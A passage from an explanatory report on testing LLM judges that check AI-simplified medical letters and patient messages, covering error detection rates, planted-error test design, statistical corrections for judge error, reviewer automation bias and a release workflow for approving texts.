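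The best judge, Mistral Small 3.1, had an overall Kendall's W of 0.66, which the team describes as moderate to high agreement. W runs from 0 to 1, but for two raters it relates to the rank correlation *r* by

W = (1 + *r*) / 2

so a W of 0.5 means the two rankings are unrelated. If each figure compares one judge with the radiologists' agreed scores, as the design suggests, 0.66 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.32. For completeness, Mistral's best W of 0.73 corresponds to 0.46.

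The scores also changed with the scale. Mistral gave one summary 3 out of 4 for completeness, then 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults each time. Describing every point on the scale didn't help any of the six models, and the judges tended to give lower scores when they had the longest descriptions. Describing only the two ends worked at least as well overall.

The judges were weakest at finding invented claims. One missed a summary's false statement that a patient abused alcohol. Another flagged "non-small-cell lung cancer" as unsupported because the record's diagnosis code covered any cancer of the lower lobe. It overlooked the detailed diagnosis in the same record, squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer. Jung and colleagues' judge also rejected correct changes in terminology.

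Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to look for hallucinations in complex medical text. This is sound advice for a hospital that can only run smaller models like the ones they tested, which gave one verdict on a whole summary of a record of up to 4,600 words. It goes too far as a general rule, because Fox and colleagues' judges usually ranked notes with added or altered content below the correct version.

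### One judge or several

Majority voting means running several judges, or one judge several times, and accepting the verdict that most of them give. If three judges each catch 60% of faulty texts and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will catch about 65% of faulty texts and wrongly flag about 3% of good ones.

| Rule | Faulty texts caught | Good texts flagged |
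|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 10% |
| At least two of three flag the text | 65% | 3% |
| At least one of three flags the text | 94% | 27% |

Voting mainly removes false alarms. To avoid missing errors, it is better to send a text to a reviewer when any judge flags it, though this means more reviewing.

Voting is useful for unstable verdicts, but it can't find an error that every judge misses. LLM judges share many of their mistakes, so voting helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Asking the same judge eight times instead of once improved Fox and colleagues' paired scores for omissions by less than four percentage points on average. In Aali and colleagues' test, combining two trained OpenAI models gave an F1 of 0.864 for the safe-or-unsafe decision, against 0.858 for untrained GPT-4o alone.

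A hospital might also give the judge a reference answer, such as an expert's plain version of the same report, but this helps only if the reference is accurate. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinical notes written as references for two public collections and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. A judge that relied on such a note would mark correct statements as errors. A short list of facts that an expert has checked against the source is a safer reference than a whole text.

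### Biases and what helps against them

LLM judges can be too lenient. Aali and colleagues give the example of a summary that suggested pneumonia although the radiology report had found no sign of it. The physician rated the summary high risk, while untrained GPT-4o rated it low risk. Li and colleagues describe an AI examiner in medical education that marked generously until it was told to be strict.

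A stricter prompt alone doesn't make an LLM judge better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of a prompt on clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, and one version also required completeness. The stricter version caught 97% of the faulty texts, compared with 88% for the other, but it also flagged 73% of the correct ones, compared with 53%. Basing the verdict on a list of specific errors, as in the prompt above, at least lets a reviewer see why a text passed, though the judge can still grade those errors too mildly.

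A preference for longer text would be a particular problem in judging simplifications, because it would reward added explanations, which are often the hardest claims to verify. Evidence for this preference is mixed and mostly from outside medicine. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites one study that found judges favour longer answers and another that found no such bias. Counting the errors in each text avoids asking which is better. If a comparison is necessary, Li and colleagues recommend controlling length and swapping the order of the two texts, though only 8 of their 134 studies used calibration methods of this kind.

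A judge may also favour writing by its own model family, or miss the errors that family tends to make. This concern is reasonable, but the effect has been little measured in medicine. Using a judge from another company and hiding which model wrote the text are simple precautions, but they don't remove weaknesses that all the models share. When Fox and colleagues replaced their GPT judge with a Gemini model, the new judge still detected added or altered statements far better than omissions.

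Judges can also rely on their own medical knowledge instead of the source text. In one of Aali and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about fluorouracil, a skin cancer treatment, by stating that redness typically starts within two to four days. The physician rated the answer a moderate risk because nothing in the input supported it, while GPT-4o rated it no risk. This evidence is indirect because the input was only the patient's question, which couldn't have supported any answer.

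Li and colleagues cite a stronger hint that an LLM judge may work from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators when checking medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but agreement fell to 0.24 for concepts the researchers had altered. Working from memory would explain the drop, though there could be other causes.

Requiring the judge to quote a source passage for every claim should help, since it can't quote support that isn't there, but nobody appears to have measured how much. The drug X example can't show whether a judge is relying on memory instead of the source, because no model has any memory of an invented drug. A hospital should test the judge on a real drug, using a source whose findings differ from the usual evidence, such as the small statin trial that found no difference in heart attacks.

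Finally, verdicts can change between runs. Fox and colleagues' eight simple designs gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time across three runs. On omissions, the best design's paired score ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 between runs, while a method that checked each fact separately stayed between 0.77 and 0.80. Asking small factual questions therefore reduces instability more than using a finer scale. A fixed model version and the lowest temperature setting also help, but a judge can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

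### Judges built on 2026 models

Newer models still have these weaknesses. With the single prompt that lists the facts first, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 34% of notes with an omission in Fox and colleagues' tests and flagged 6% of complete ones, about the same as the GPT judge. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 matched experts only 66% of the time when deciding whether a medical term was a correct, broader, narrower or irrelevant match for another. Simplification requires the same distinction whenever a general word replaces a technical one.

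*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a contest in which Gemma 4 31B checked every claim in AI-written consultation notes. It judged only 0.08% of the claims in the best system's notes to be hallucinations, which could mean that the notes were excellent or that the judge was lenient. Across 21 systems, the judge's faithfulness scores closely followed a simpler score based on matching medical terms (rank correlation 0.91). But the simpler score used reference notes written by language models, so both measures depend on LLMs, and their agreement can't show that either is right.

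No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 as judges of simplified patient texts. They may well do better than the judges described here, especially with long sources and difficult terminology.

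## Testing the judge and dividing the work with experts

In the studies described so far, LLM judges caught from under a tenth to nearly all of the faulty texts, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of error. A hospital therefore has to test its own judge on the kind of text it sends out, against errors that experts have confirmed. The test also shows how much of the experts' reading the judge can take over.

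### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose experts check 1,000 claims from simplified texts and find 20 wrong ones. A judge that passes every claim agrees with the experts on 980 of them, or 98%. A second judge catches 16 of the 20 wrong claims but also flags 49 of the 980 correct ones, so it agrees with the experts on 947 claims, or 94.7%. Measured by agreement, the second judge looks worse than the first, which catches no errors.

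*Sensitivity* is the share of faulty items that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound items that it passes. Together they show how the two judges differ.

| | Passes everything | Catches 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98% | 94.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.36 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |

Kappa is zero for the first judge because its 98% agreement is exactly what chance would produce. AC1, which is often high when errors are rare, ranks these judges in the wrong order.

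The same thing happened in a real test. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) used six models that hospitals can host themselves to judge 710 sections of plain-language letters to cancer patients. Llama 3.3 had written the letters for the group's earlier study of tumour board reports. A section counted as faulty if either of two oncologists had marked a major or critical error in it.

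Sensitivity ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt, while the median AC1 was about 0.84. The judge that found the most errors, a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest AC1 (0.52), so choosing a judge by AC1 would have ruled it out.

No prompt was best for every model. Adding the human raters' training rules to the prompt raised sensitivity for four of the six models but lowered it by 10 percentage points for the medical model MedGemma. Adding worked examples raised one model's sensitivity by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. A test result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested together, and a hospital that changes either has to repeat the test.

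### Texts the judge has not seen

People who build a judge usually run it on some texts, look at its mistakes and adjust the prompt. If they then report its accuracy on the same texts, the figure will be too high, because they have fitted the prompt to those mistakes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts even informal changes, such as rewording a prompt after glancing at a few disagreements, as a form of cheating. Developers need to test the judge on a second set of texts that nobody has used for tuning.

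Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, refined their judge on 132 questions invented by two physicians, including borderline cases. They then fixed the prompt and ran the judge on a separate set of 1,285 real exchanges with patients.

The experts should label the test texts before they see the judge's verdicts, since a confident verdict could sway them. As in any expert review, two experts should work independently, and a serious error should count if either can prove it.

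The test set also has to resemble the texts the judge will check. The simplest way to do this is to draw texts at random from a week or a month of the hospital's output. But if 1% of texts contain a serious error, experts would have to read about 5,000 to find 50 faulty ones, and most of those would probably have the same few kinds of error. It is more practical to add errors to texts deliberately.

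### Planting errors by type

A tester plants one known error in a copy of each simplified text that experts have approved. The table shows how this could work with the full drug X text, which includes the qualifiers and the bleeding figures.

| Type | Change to the correct text | Should the judge flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number | the two bleeding figures swap places | yes |
| Lost qualifier | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | yes |
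| Overgeneralisation | "people over 65" becomes "adults" | yes |
| Omission | the sentence about bleeding disappears | yes |
| Invented claim | "Most of the bleeding was mild" appears | yes |
| Harmless change | "dummy pill" gains "(a pill with no medicine in it)" | no |

The unaltered texts and the harmless changes measure specificity. Without the harmless changes, a judge could score well by flagging every text that contains something absent from the source, including helpful definitions.

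*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed method for planting errors in answers to health questions. Most of the steps also apply to simplified texts. Its 13 error types include overgeneralisation, omission, overconfidence, wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80.

Two models first decided which types of error could apply to an answer, since an answer that mentions no medicine can't have a wrong dose. Another model then introduced one error without changing anything else. Software confirmed that the edit matched the model's description of it, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and didn't make the answer read oddly. If an answer failed, the model tried once more, and the researchers discarded the answer if it failed again.

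Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, then examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each pair gave the same verdict only 69% of the time, so a tester should have people review planted errors before counting them as serious.

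Planted errors can spoil a test if no one checks them first. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, a 2026 paper on automatic scoring of radiology reports, clinicians found that some planted errors hadn't changed the meaning. One pair of reports was identical. In another, the model was supposed to reverse a finding but only replaced "In comparison with" with "Compared with". The test would have marked a judge wrong for correctly passing these texts.

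Omissions are especially hard to create deliberately because documents repeat facts. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, and only 71 passed a check. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Farrow and colleagues used their planted errors to test rubrics, the lists of criteria that LLM judges use to score medical answers. Adding an error often left the score unchanged. One answer with a hundredfold dose error scored about as well as the safe version. The rubrics caught errors best when a criterion named the fact to check, and they often missed errors that the rubric writers hadn't anticipated. Criteria written for the known error types caught more of those errors but also flagged some of the original answers.

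A test therefore needs separate results for each type of error. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors of each of the five types in the table, and its judge catches 40% of the omissions and 90% of each other type. Its overall sensitivity would be 80%. But omissions were the most common type of error in both Grolleau and colleagues' discharge summaries and Asgari and colleagues' GPT-4 notes. If the errors had the same mix as the major errors in Asgari's notes, 77% of which were omissions, the same judge would catch only about 51%.

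Fifty errors of each type is a reasonable minimum, though the estimates will still be rough. A judge that catches 40 of 50 errors has a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval is 74% to 85%.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the test should include every natural error that the hospital's reviewers have found. If the judge does much worse on the natural errors, its results on planted errors are too optimistic.

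### A jury that looks for key facts

Grolleau and colleagues tested the jury of ten language models that votes on whether a discharge summary includes three key facts chosen by doctors. The test covered 30 patients, 90 facts and the summaries that two AI systems wrote for each patient. Seven physicians independently marked each fact as present or absent, and their majority vote served as the reference standard.

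The jury agreed with the panel at a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92) on the summaries by the GPT-4o system. To estimate how well a single physician would do, the researchers compared each of the seven with the majority of the other six, which gave an average kappa of 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83). The jury's kappa was 0.75 on the summaries by the second system, which used DeepSeek-R1, only two points above the single physician.

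The researchers conclude that the jury is no worse than one physician, within a margin of 10 points of kappa. The evidence supports this well for the first system. For the second, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points worse to 15 points better, so the jury could be slightly worse than the margin allows.

The comparison covers only whether key facts were present. Doctors had already chosen those facts, so the jury did not have to work out whether anything else was missing, which LLM judges do badly. The jury also looked for contradictions, and the researchers describe some that it caught, but they did not compare those verdicts with the panel's. A summary could include all three facts, wrongly add "and is safe", and still pass the part of the test that the physicians validated.

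The result suggests a useful way to divide the work. A doctor who knows the patient can quickly list a few facts that the text must contain, and the models can check every draft for them.

### A judge of faithfulness and bias

Chan and colleagues validated the GPT-5.2 judge they used to check plain-language summaries. Three medical annotators labelled 77 claims from the summaries, and the judge matched the majority label on 90.9%. It matched individual annotators 87–92% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 86–90% of the time.

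The judge thus agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, as did the claim checker in SciConBench. But with only 77 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 96%. Agreement is also a weak measure, as described above, because the source abstracts supported nearly all the claims that the better models restated. A judge that approved every restated claim would have agreed with the annotators on most of them.

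The same judge was much worse at judging whether a summary introduced or reinforced biased views of protected groups, such as ethnic minorities. It matched the majority of four annotators on only 60% of summaries. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 40% to 100%, so the low score was partly due to the question itself. The majority's answer is a weak standard for testing a judge if experts can't agree on what counts as bias.

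This weakens another of Chan and colleagues' results. Their judge found no bias in summaries by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but a judge that misses most cases will also report a rate near zero. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, makes the general point that the true error rate can't be inferred from a judge's report of 0% unless people have checked some of the same material.

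A judge can be better at rating one quality than another, so each has to be tested separately. In Bulla and colleagues' study of answers to questions about eye problems, the judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist with a kappa of 0.79 for accuracy and 0.44 for completeness. A junior eye doctor did worse than the judge on accuracy (0.66) but better on completeness (0.57).

### A judge of answers to surgical patients

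Collaco and colleagues' test is the largest of these and the closest to everyday use. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery, for example about fasting, medicines and wound care. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians independently reviewed each exchange and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help when needed.

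The judge sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. It chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85).

The more useful figures for checking safety concern the 357 replies that the physicians considered wrong, incomplete or otherwise inappropriate. The judge caught 322 of them, a sensitivity of 90.2%. It wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 good replies, a specificity of 94.6%. The paper swaps these two names because it treats a correct reply as the "positive" result, so comparing judges across studies requires checking which result each study counts as positive.

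In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge marked the reply as too vague, for instance about timing. In another ten, the assistant had referred the patient to emergency services and the judge rated this as unhelpful or excessive. A clinician could reasonably agree with the judge on some of these.

Both the assistant and the judge ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same errors. Some patients contributed many exchanges, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The judge could also check replies against the approved guidance, and the physicians counted unhelpful replies as bad. So the 90% does not estimate how often the judge would catch a dangerous sentence in a simplified letter.

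Errors occurred in 28% of replies, and 87% of the judge's flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be lower if errors were rarer. If only 1% of replies had contained errors, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have been right in about one flag out of seven.

### Sorting 10,000 texts

Suppose a hospital simplifies 10,000 texts a year, and 1% of them contain a serious error. Its judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

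| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No serious error | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

If experts read only the flagged texts, they read 1,070 instead of 10,000, which takes about 89 hours instead of 833 at five minutes per text. However, 20 texts with serious errors reach patients without expert review, or about 1 in 450 of the texts that the judge passes.

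About 12 of every 13 flagged texts are false alarms, so reviewers may start to skim. They should read the whole text even when the judge quotes the suspect words, because the judge may flag a text for the wrong reason and miss a real error elsewhere in it.

The hospital can usually make the judge stricter or more lenient, for example by having it flag a text for any doubtful claim or only for a critical one. The next table uses invented figures to show the trade-off.

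| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Texts to read | Errors that pass unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 60% | 4,055 | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 1,070 | 20 |
| Lenient | 60% | 98% | 258 | 40 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one means experts must read almost 3,000 more texts to stop 15 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors could do. The extra reading may be worthwhile for discharge letters with medicine doses, but it probably isn't for reports on minor sprains.

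Using the judge to choose which texts experts read is suitable only when serious errors are rare. Pakull and colleagues' earlier study found critical errors in at least 20% of tumour board letters. If 2,000 of the 10,000 texts had such errors, the middle setting would pass 400 of them, and one in 19 of the texts that reached patients without expert review would contain a serious error. When errors are this common, experts have to read every text, and the judge can only help them find the errors faster.

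The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that experts correct every error the judge flags. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the hospital's reviewers caught a third of the 80, about 73 of the original 100 errors would still reach patients. Flags that mark the suspect words should help reviewers catch more, and the hospital can measure this by planting errors in the flagged material.

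### Working back from flags to errors

If a hospital knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can use the share of texts the judge flags to estimate the share that contain errors. The flagged share alone can be far too high, as in the example, where the judge flags 10.7% of texts but only 1% contain errors.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Call the true error rate *r*. Some flags come from faulty texts, and some are false alarms on sound texts, so

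flag rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Rearranging this gives

*r* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the numbers above, it gives

(0.107 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.70 = 1%

The formula gives the correct error rate here because the example supplies the exact specificity, but a real hospital has to estimate it. Suppose the hospital estimated the specificity at 91% from its test when the true value is 90%. The corrected error rate would then be 0.017 / 0.71 = 2.4%. An estimate of 89% would give −0.4%, which is impossible. An error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the result by more than the error rate the hospital is trying to measure.

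Experts would have to label about 3,500 accurate texts to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point. If they instead read 3,500 random texts and counted the errors, they could estimate the error rate to within about a third of a point without using the judge.

The correction also fails when a judge can hardly tell good texts from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. One judge in Fox and colleagues' tests flagged notes with an omission only 1.8 percentage points more often than complete ones. The denominator for that judge would be 0.018, so any error in the numerator would be multiplied by more than 50.

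Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is worth using. They compared two ways of using the same number of expert labels: measuring the judge's accuracy and correcting its verdicts on an unlimited number of texts, or counting errors from the expert labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, their result implies that both must be at least 85% for the correction to help at all. If both are 90%, it helps when the true error rate is between about 17% and 83%.

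At an error rate of 1%, Lee and colleagues' formula requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99% for the judge to help. With the example's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, the corrected estimate would need about 19 times as many expert labels as a direct count to be equally precise. Lee and colleagues also tested seven current judges on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

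The correction is more useful for common errors, such as minor omissions in long letters. Any corrected rate should be reported with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about both the judge and the texts, like the one Lee and colleagues give.

### How many texts experts must read

If experts read a random sample and find no serious errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. With an error rate *p*, the chance that *n* random texts are all free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If experts find no serious errors in 300 texts, the error rate could still be about 1%. For a hospital that sends out 10,000 texts, that could mean 100 texts with serious errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, experts would need to check 3,000 texts and find no serious errors.

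One error in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. A hospital should set its sample size and acceptable error rate before the reading starts, because it will be tempting to explain away a single error afterwards.

A random sample is also the only way to learn about the texts that the judge passes. In the example, 20 of those 8,930 texts are faulty. Experts who read 300 of them at random would have about an even chance of finding no faulty ones. To confirm that the fault rate is as low as the true rate, they would need to read more than 1,300 and find no faulty ones.

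Experts can still get a fair estimate of the error rate by reading both the flagged texts and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they read all 1,070 flagged texts and find 80 errors, then read 300 random texts from the rest and find one. Each text in that sample represents about 30 unflagged texts, so the estimated total is 80 + 30 = 110 errors, or 1.1% of the 10,000 texts. This calculation doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

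If the experts had instead read 1,370 texts chosen at random from all 10,000, their estimate would have been about as precise, but they would have found only about 14 errors to correct. Reading the flagged texts plus a random sample of the others therefore protects more patients for the same work.

### Combining an expert sample with the judge's scores

*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general way to combine the two. Experts label a random sample, the judge scores every text, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off. In one common form, the estimate is

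expert rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate overall − judge's flag rate in the sample)

The part in brackets corrects for chance differences between the sample and the full set of texts. If the judge flags a larger share of texts in the sample than in the full set, the sample probably also has a larger share of faulty texts, so the correction lowers the estimate. The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the judge's ratings get. The method chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. When λ = 0, the judge's ratings have no effect.

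Suppose experts read 500 random texts and find errors in 5 (1.0%). The judge flags 11.0% of those 500 and 10.7% of all 10,000. For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the best weight λ for the judge's correction is about 0.07, so the estimate is 1.0% + 0.07 × (10.7% − 11.0%) = 0.98%. With λ = 1, the estimate would be 0.7%, and the confidence interval would be about three times as wide as without the judge, because the judge's false alarms far outnumber the real errors.

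Arawjo gives a formula for how much the judge adds:

effective sample = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of texts the experts labelled, *N* is the total number of texts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is only 0.05, so the 500 expert labels are worth about 525. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use for this purpose.

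How much a judge adds to expert labels depends heavily on how common errors are. For the judge of replies to surgical patients, the squared correlation (ρ²) between its verdicts and the physicians' was 0.70, so with its help, 500 labels from 10,000 such replies would be as informative as about 1,500 without it. If 1% of the replies contained errors and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, ρ² would drop to 0.12, and the 500 labels would be as informative as about 565.

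Arawjo suggests at least 30 expert labels for each version being compared. That can be enough for quality ratings, where every text gets a score. But if 1% of texts contain a serious error, a sample of 30 would include none of them about three-quarters of the time.

This method assumes that the labelled texts have the same mix of errors as the rest, so the sample must be random and a hospital can't use its planted errors. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix differs, but only if the judge is just as good at finding errors in the labelled texts as in the others. Planted errors may break that assumption too.

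The correction matters even when the judge seems to agree closely with people, particularly when a hospital compares two simplification prompts. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected scores on rating scales were most likely to produce a false difference when agreement was high, around the level often called "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one setting a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave a false positive in about 37% of comparisons, compared with the accepted rate of 5%. These errors come from small, consistent biases that barely affect agreement statistics but all shift the comparison in the same direction.

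Arawjo constructs an example of a problem that could easily arise with patient texts. A developer adds rules for plain writing to a prompt, and the judge gives 60 texts from each version a score out of 25. The new texts are really 1.5 points better, but they are also shorter, and the judge scores longer texts higher. The two effects almost cancel out, and the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower. The judge's scores agree closely with a person's ratings, at 0.83, and the developer nearly abandons a prompt that works.

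## Approving a text for patients

An estimated error rate describes thousands of texts, but a hospital also has to decide whether a particular text can go to a particular patient and who takes responsibility for it.

### From draft to patient

Take the drug X discharge letter, which the model shortened to "You will need another blood test. Look out for black stools." A careful release process could handle that draft like this:

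1. An LLM judge compares the draft with the letter and flags the missing date, haemoglobin limit and emergency instruction.
2. A reviewer reads both texts in full, including the parts the judge passed, and restores the instructions.
3. The judge checks the corrected version.
4. A named clinician signs off that exact version, and the system records the name, the date, the model and the prompt.
5. The patient sees the plain version beside the original letter, with a note that AI drafted it and a phone number for questions.
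6. Reports of problems go to someone who can correct the text.

The third step is easy to skip. If it is skipped, a reviewer could type "two months" for "two weeks", and nobody else would compare the new sentence with the source. Any later change should also cancel the sign-off, including an amendment to the original report or a translation, which is a new text with its own errors.

Hospitals should release the original without waiting for the plain version. US rules discourage them from holding back results, and a patient with an urgent finding needs to see it promptly. Showing the two versions side by side helps a relative, pharmacist or another doctor who reads the letter later. Hospitals should keep every version they send, so staff can check what a patient read.

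Patients need an easy way to report problems. People over 55 sent 65% of the messages in a large study of a US patient portal, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), so an online form alone may not be enough. When a report is correct, staff should look for the same fault in other texts from that model and prompt, and contact the patients who received them. Few patients will report false reassurance, so the hospital also has to phone a sample of patients and ask what they understood.

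When the model or prompt changes, the approval process starts again. The hospital can keep a fixed set of source texts and planted errors and run the new version on them before it goes live. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for doing this kind of testing on a separate platform, because early testing inside a live record system puts patients and data at risk. Once the new version is live, experts should read every text for a while, even if they had previously moved to reading a sample.

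### Reviewers miss errors

Approval depends on the reviewer noticing errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four. Some of the errors had serious safety implications, according to Medical Economics.

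In a survey, 90% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a review has worked.

The simulation included only twenty physicians, and they may have been less careful because no real patient received their replies. Errors may also be easier to spot in a simplified report, which can be compared line by line with its source, than in a reply to a patient, which has no source text. Every message came with a draft, so the simulation can't show how many errors the same physicians would have made without one.

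*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

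Real reviewers may find it even harder to stay alert, because serious errors are usually rarer than that. If 1% of texts contained a serious error and each text took five minutes to review, a reviewer would encounter one about every eight hours.

An LLM judge can make reviewers less careful, because a draft marked "no serious problem found" gives them a reason to skim. The hospital can hide such verdicts and show only the possible errors the judge flagged. For letters with doses or instructions, it can show these flags after the reviewer's first reading, which takes longer but keeps the reviewer's first check independent of the judge's.

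It also helps to give reviewers a task they can't complete by skimming, such as writing down the key facts in the source before they see the draft. If the hospital plants drafts with known errors to test its reviewers, the software must block those drafts from being sent to patients. There is little evidence yet on which of these measures works best for simplified texts.

### The workload objection

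The argument for mandatory expert review is that AI-simplified texts do contain errors, patients can't spot them, and nobody else will check for them. The main objection is that review takes so much time that a hospital gains nothing from using AI, or stops offering simplified texts at all.

In July 2026, news outlets reported that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing their own replies. The reports came from work at Dartmouth by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians. They trained models on most of these exchanges and tested drafts on smaller sets, including 300 real messages that paid clinicians answered with enough time to reply well.

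A fine-tuned judge model searched the draft for each sentence of the clinician's reply. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. Three small models of about 8 billion parameters, with no special preparation, averaged 0.07 for precision and 0.26 for recall. To turn the draft into their own reply, a clinician would have had to delete 93% of the draft and write 74% of the reply. Training the models on past replies raised precision to 0.15 but lowered recall to 0.16.

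In one example from the Dartmouth account, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

These figures overstate how much doctors would edit, because the clinicians wrote their replies without seeing a draft. Two good replies to the same message can differ a great deal, and a busy doctor may accept a draft they would not have written. The researchers also did not measure time, so it is an inference that doctors may spend longer editing than writing. Dartmouth lists measuring actual editing time as future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that a draft would substantially help physicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

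Evidence from live use of AI-drafted replies to patients is mixed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports quicker replies in a more recent study but no drop in after-hours work.

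The objection that AI drafts save doctors no time is weaker for simplified texts than for messages. A doctor has to answer a message anyway, so a draft that saves no time fails its main purpose. Radiologists hardly ever wrote plain versions of their reports, so reviewing one is extra work, and the question is whether helping patients understand their results is worth that time.

The next table gives a rough answer, assuming that each review takes five minutes. The error rates are the pooled estimate for radiology reports, the rate of severe factual errors in the Munich cancer reports, and the lower rate of critical errors in tumour board letters. The first column of results assumes that reviewers catch the same share of faulty drafts as Biro's physicians did.

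| Texts with a serious error | Expert time per error caught, if reviewers catch a third | If reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 28 hours | 12 hours |
| 4% | 6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 20% | 75 minutes | 31 minutes |

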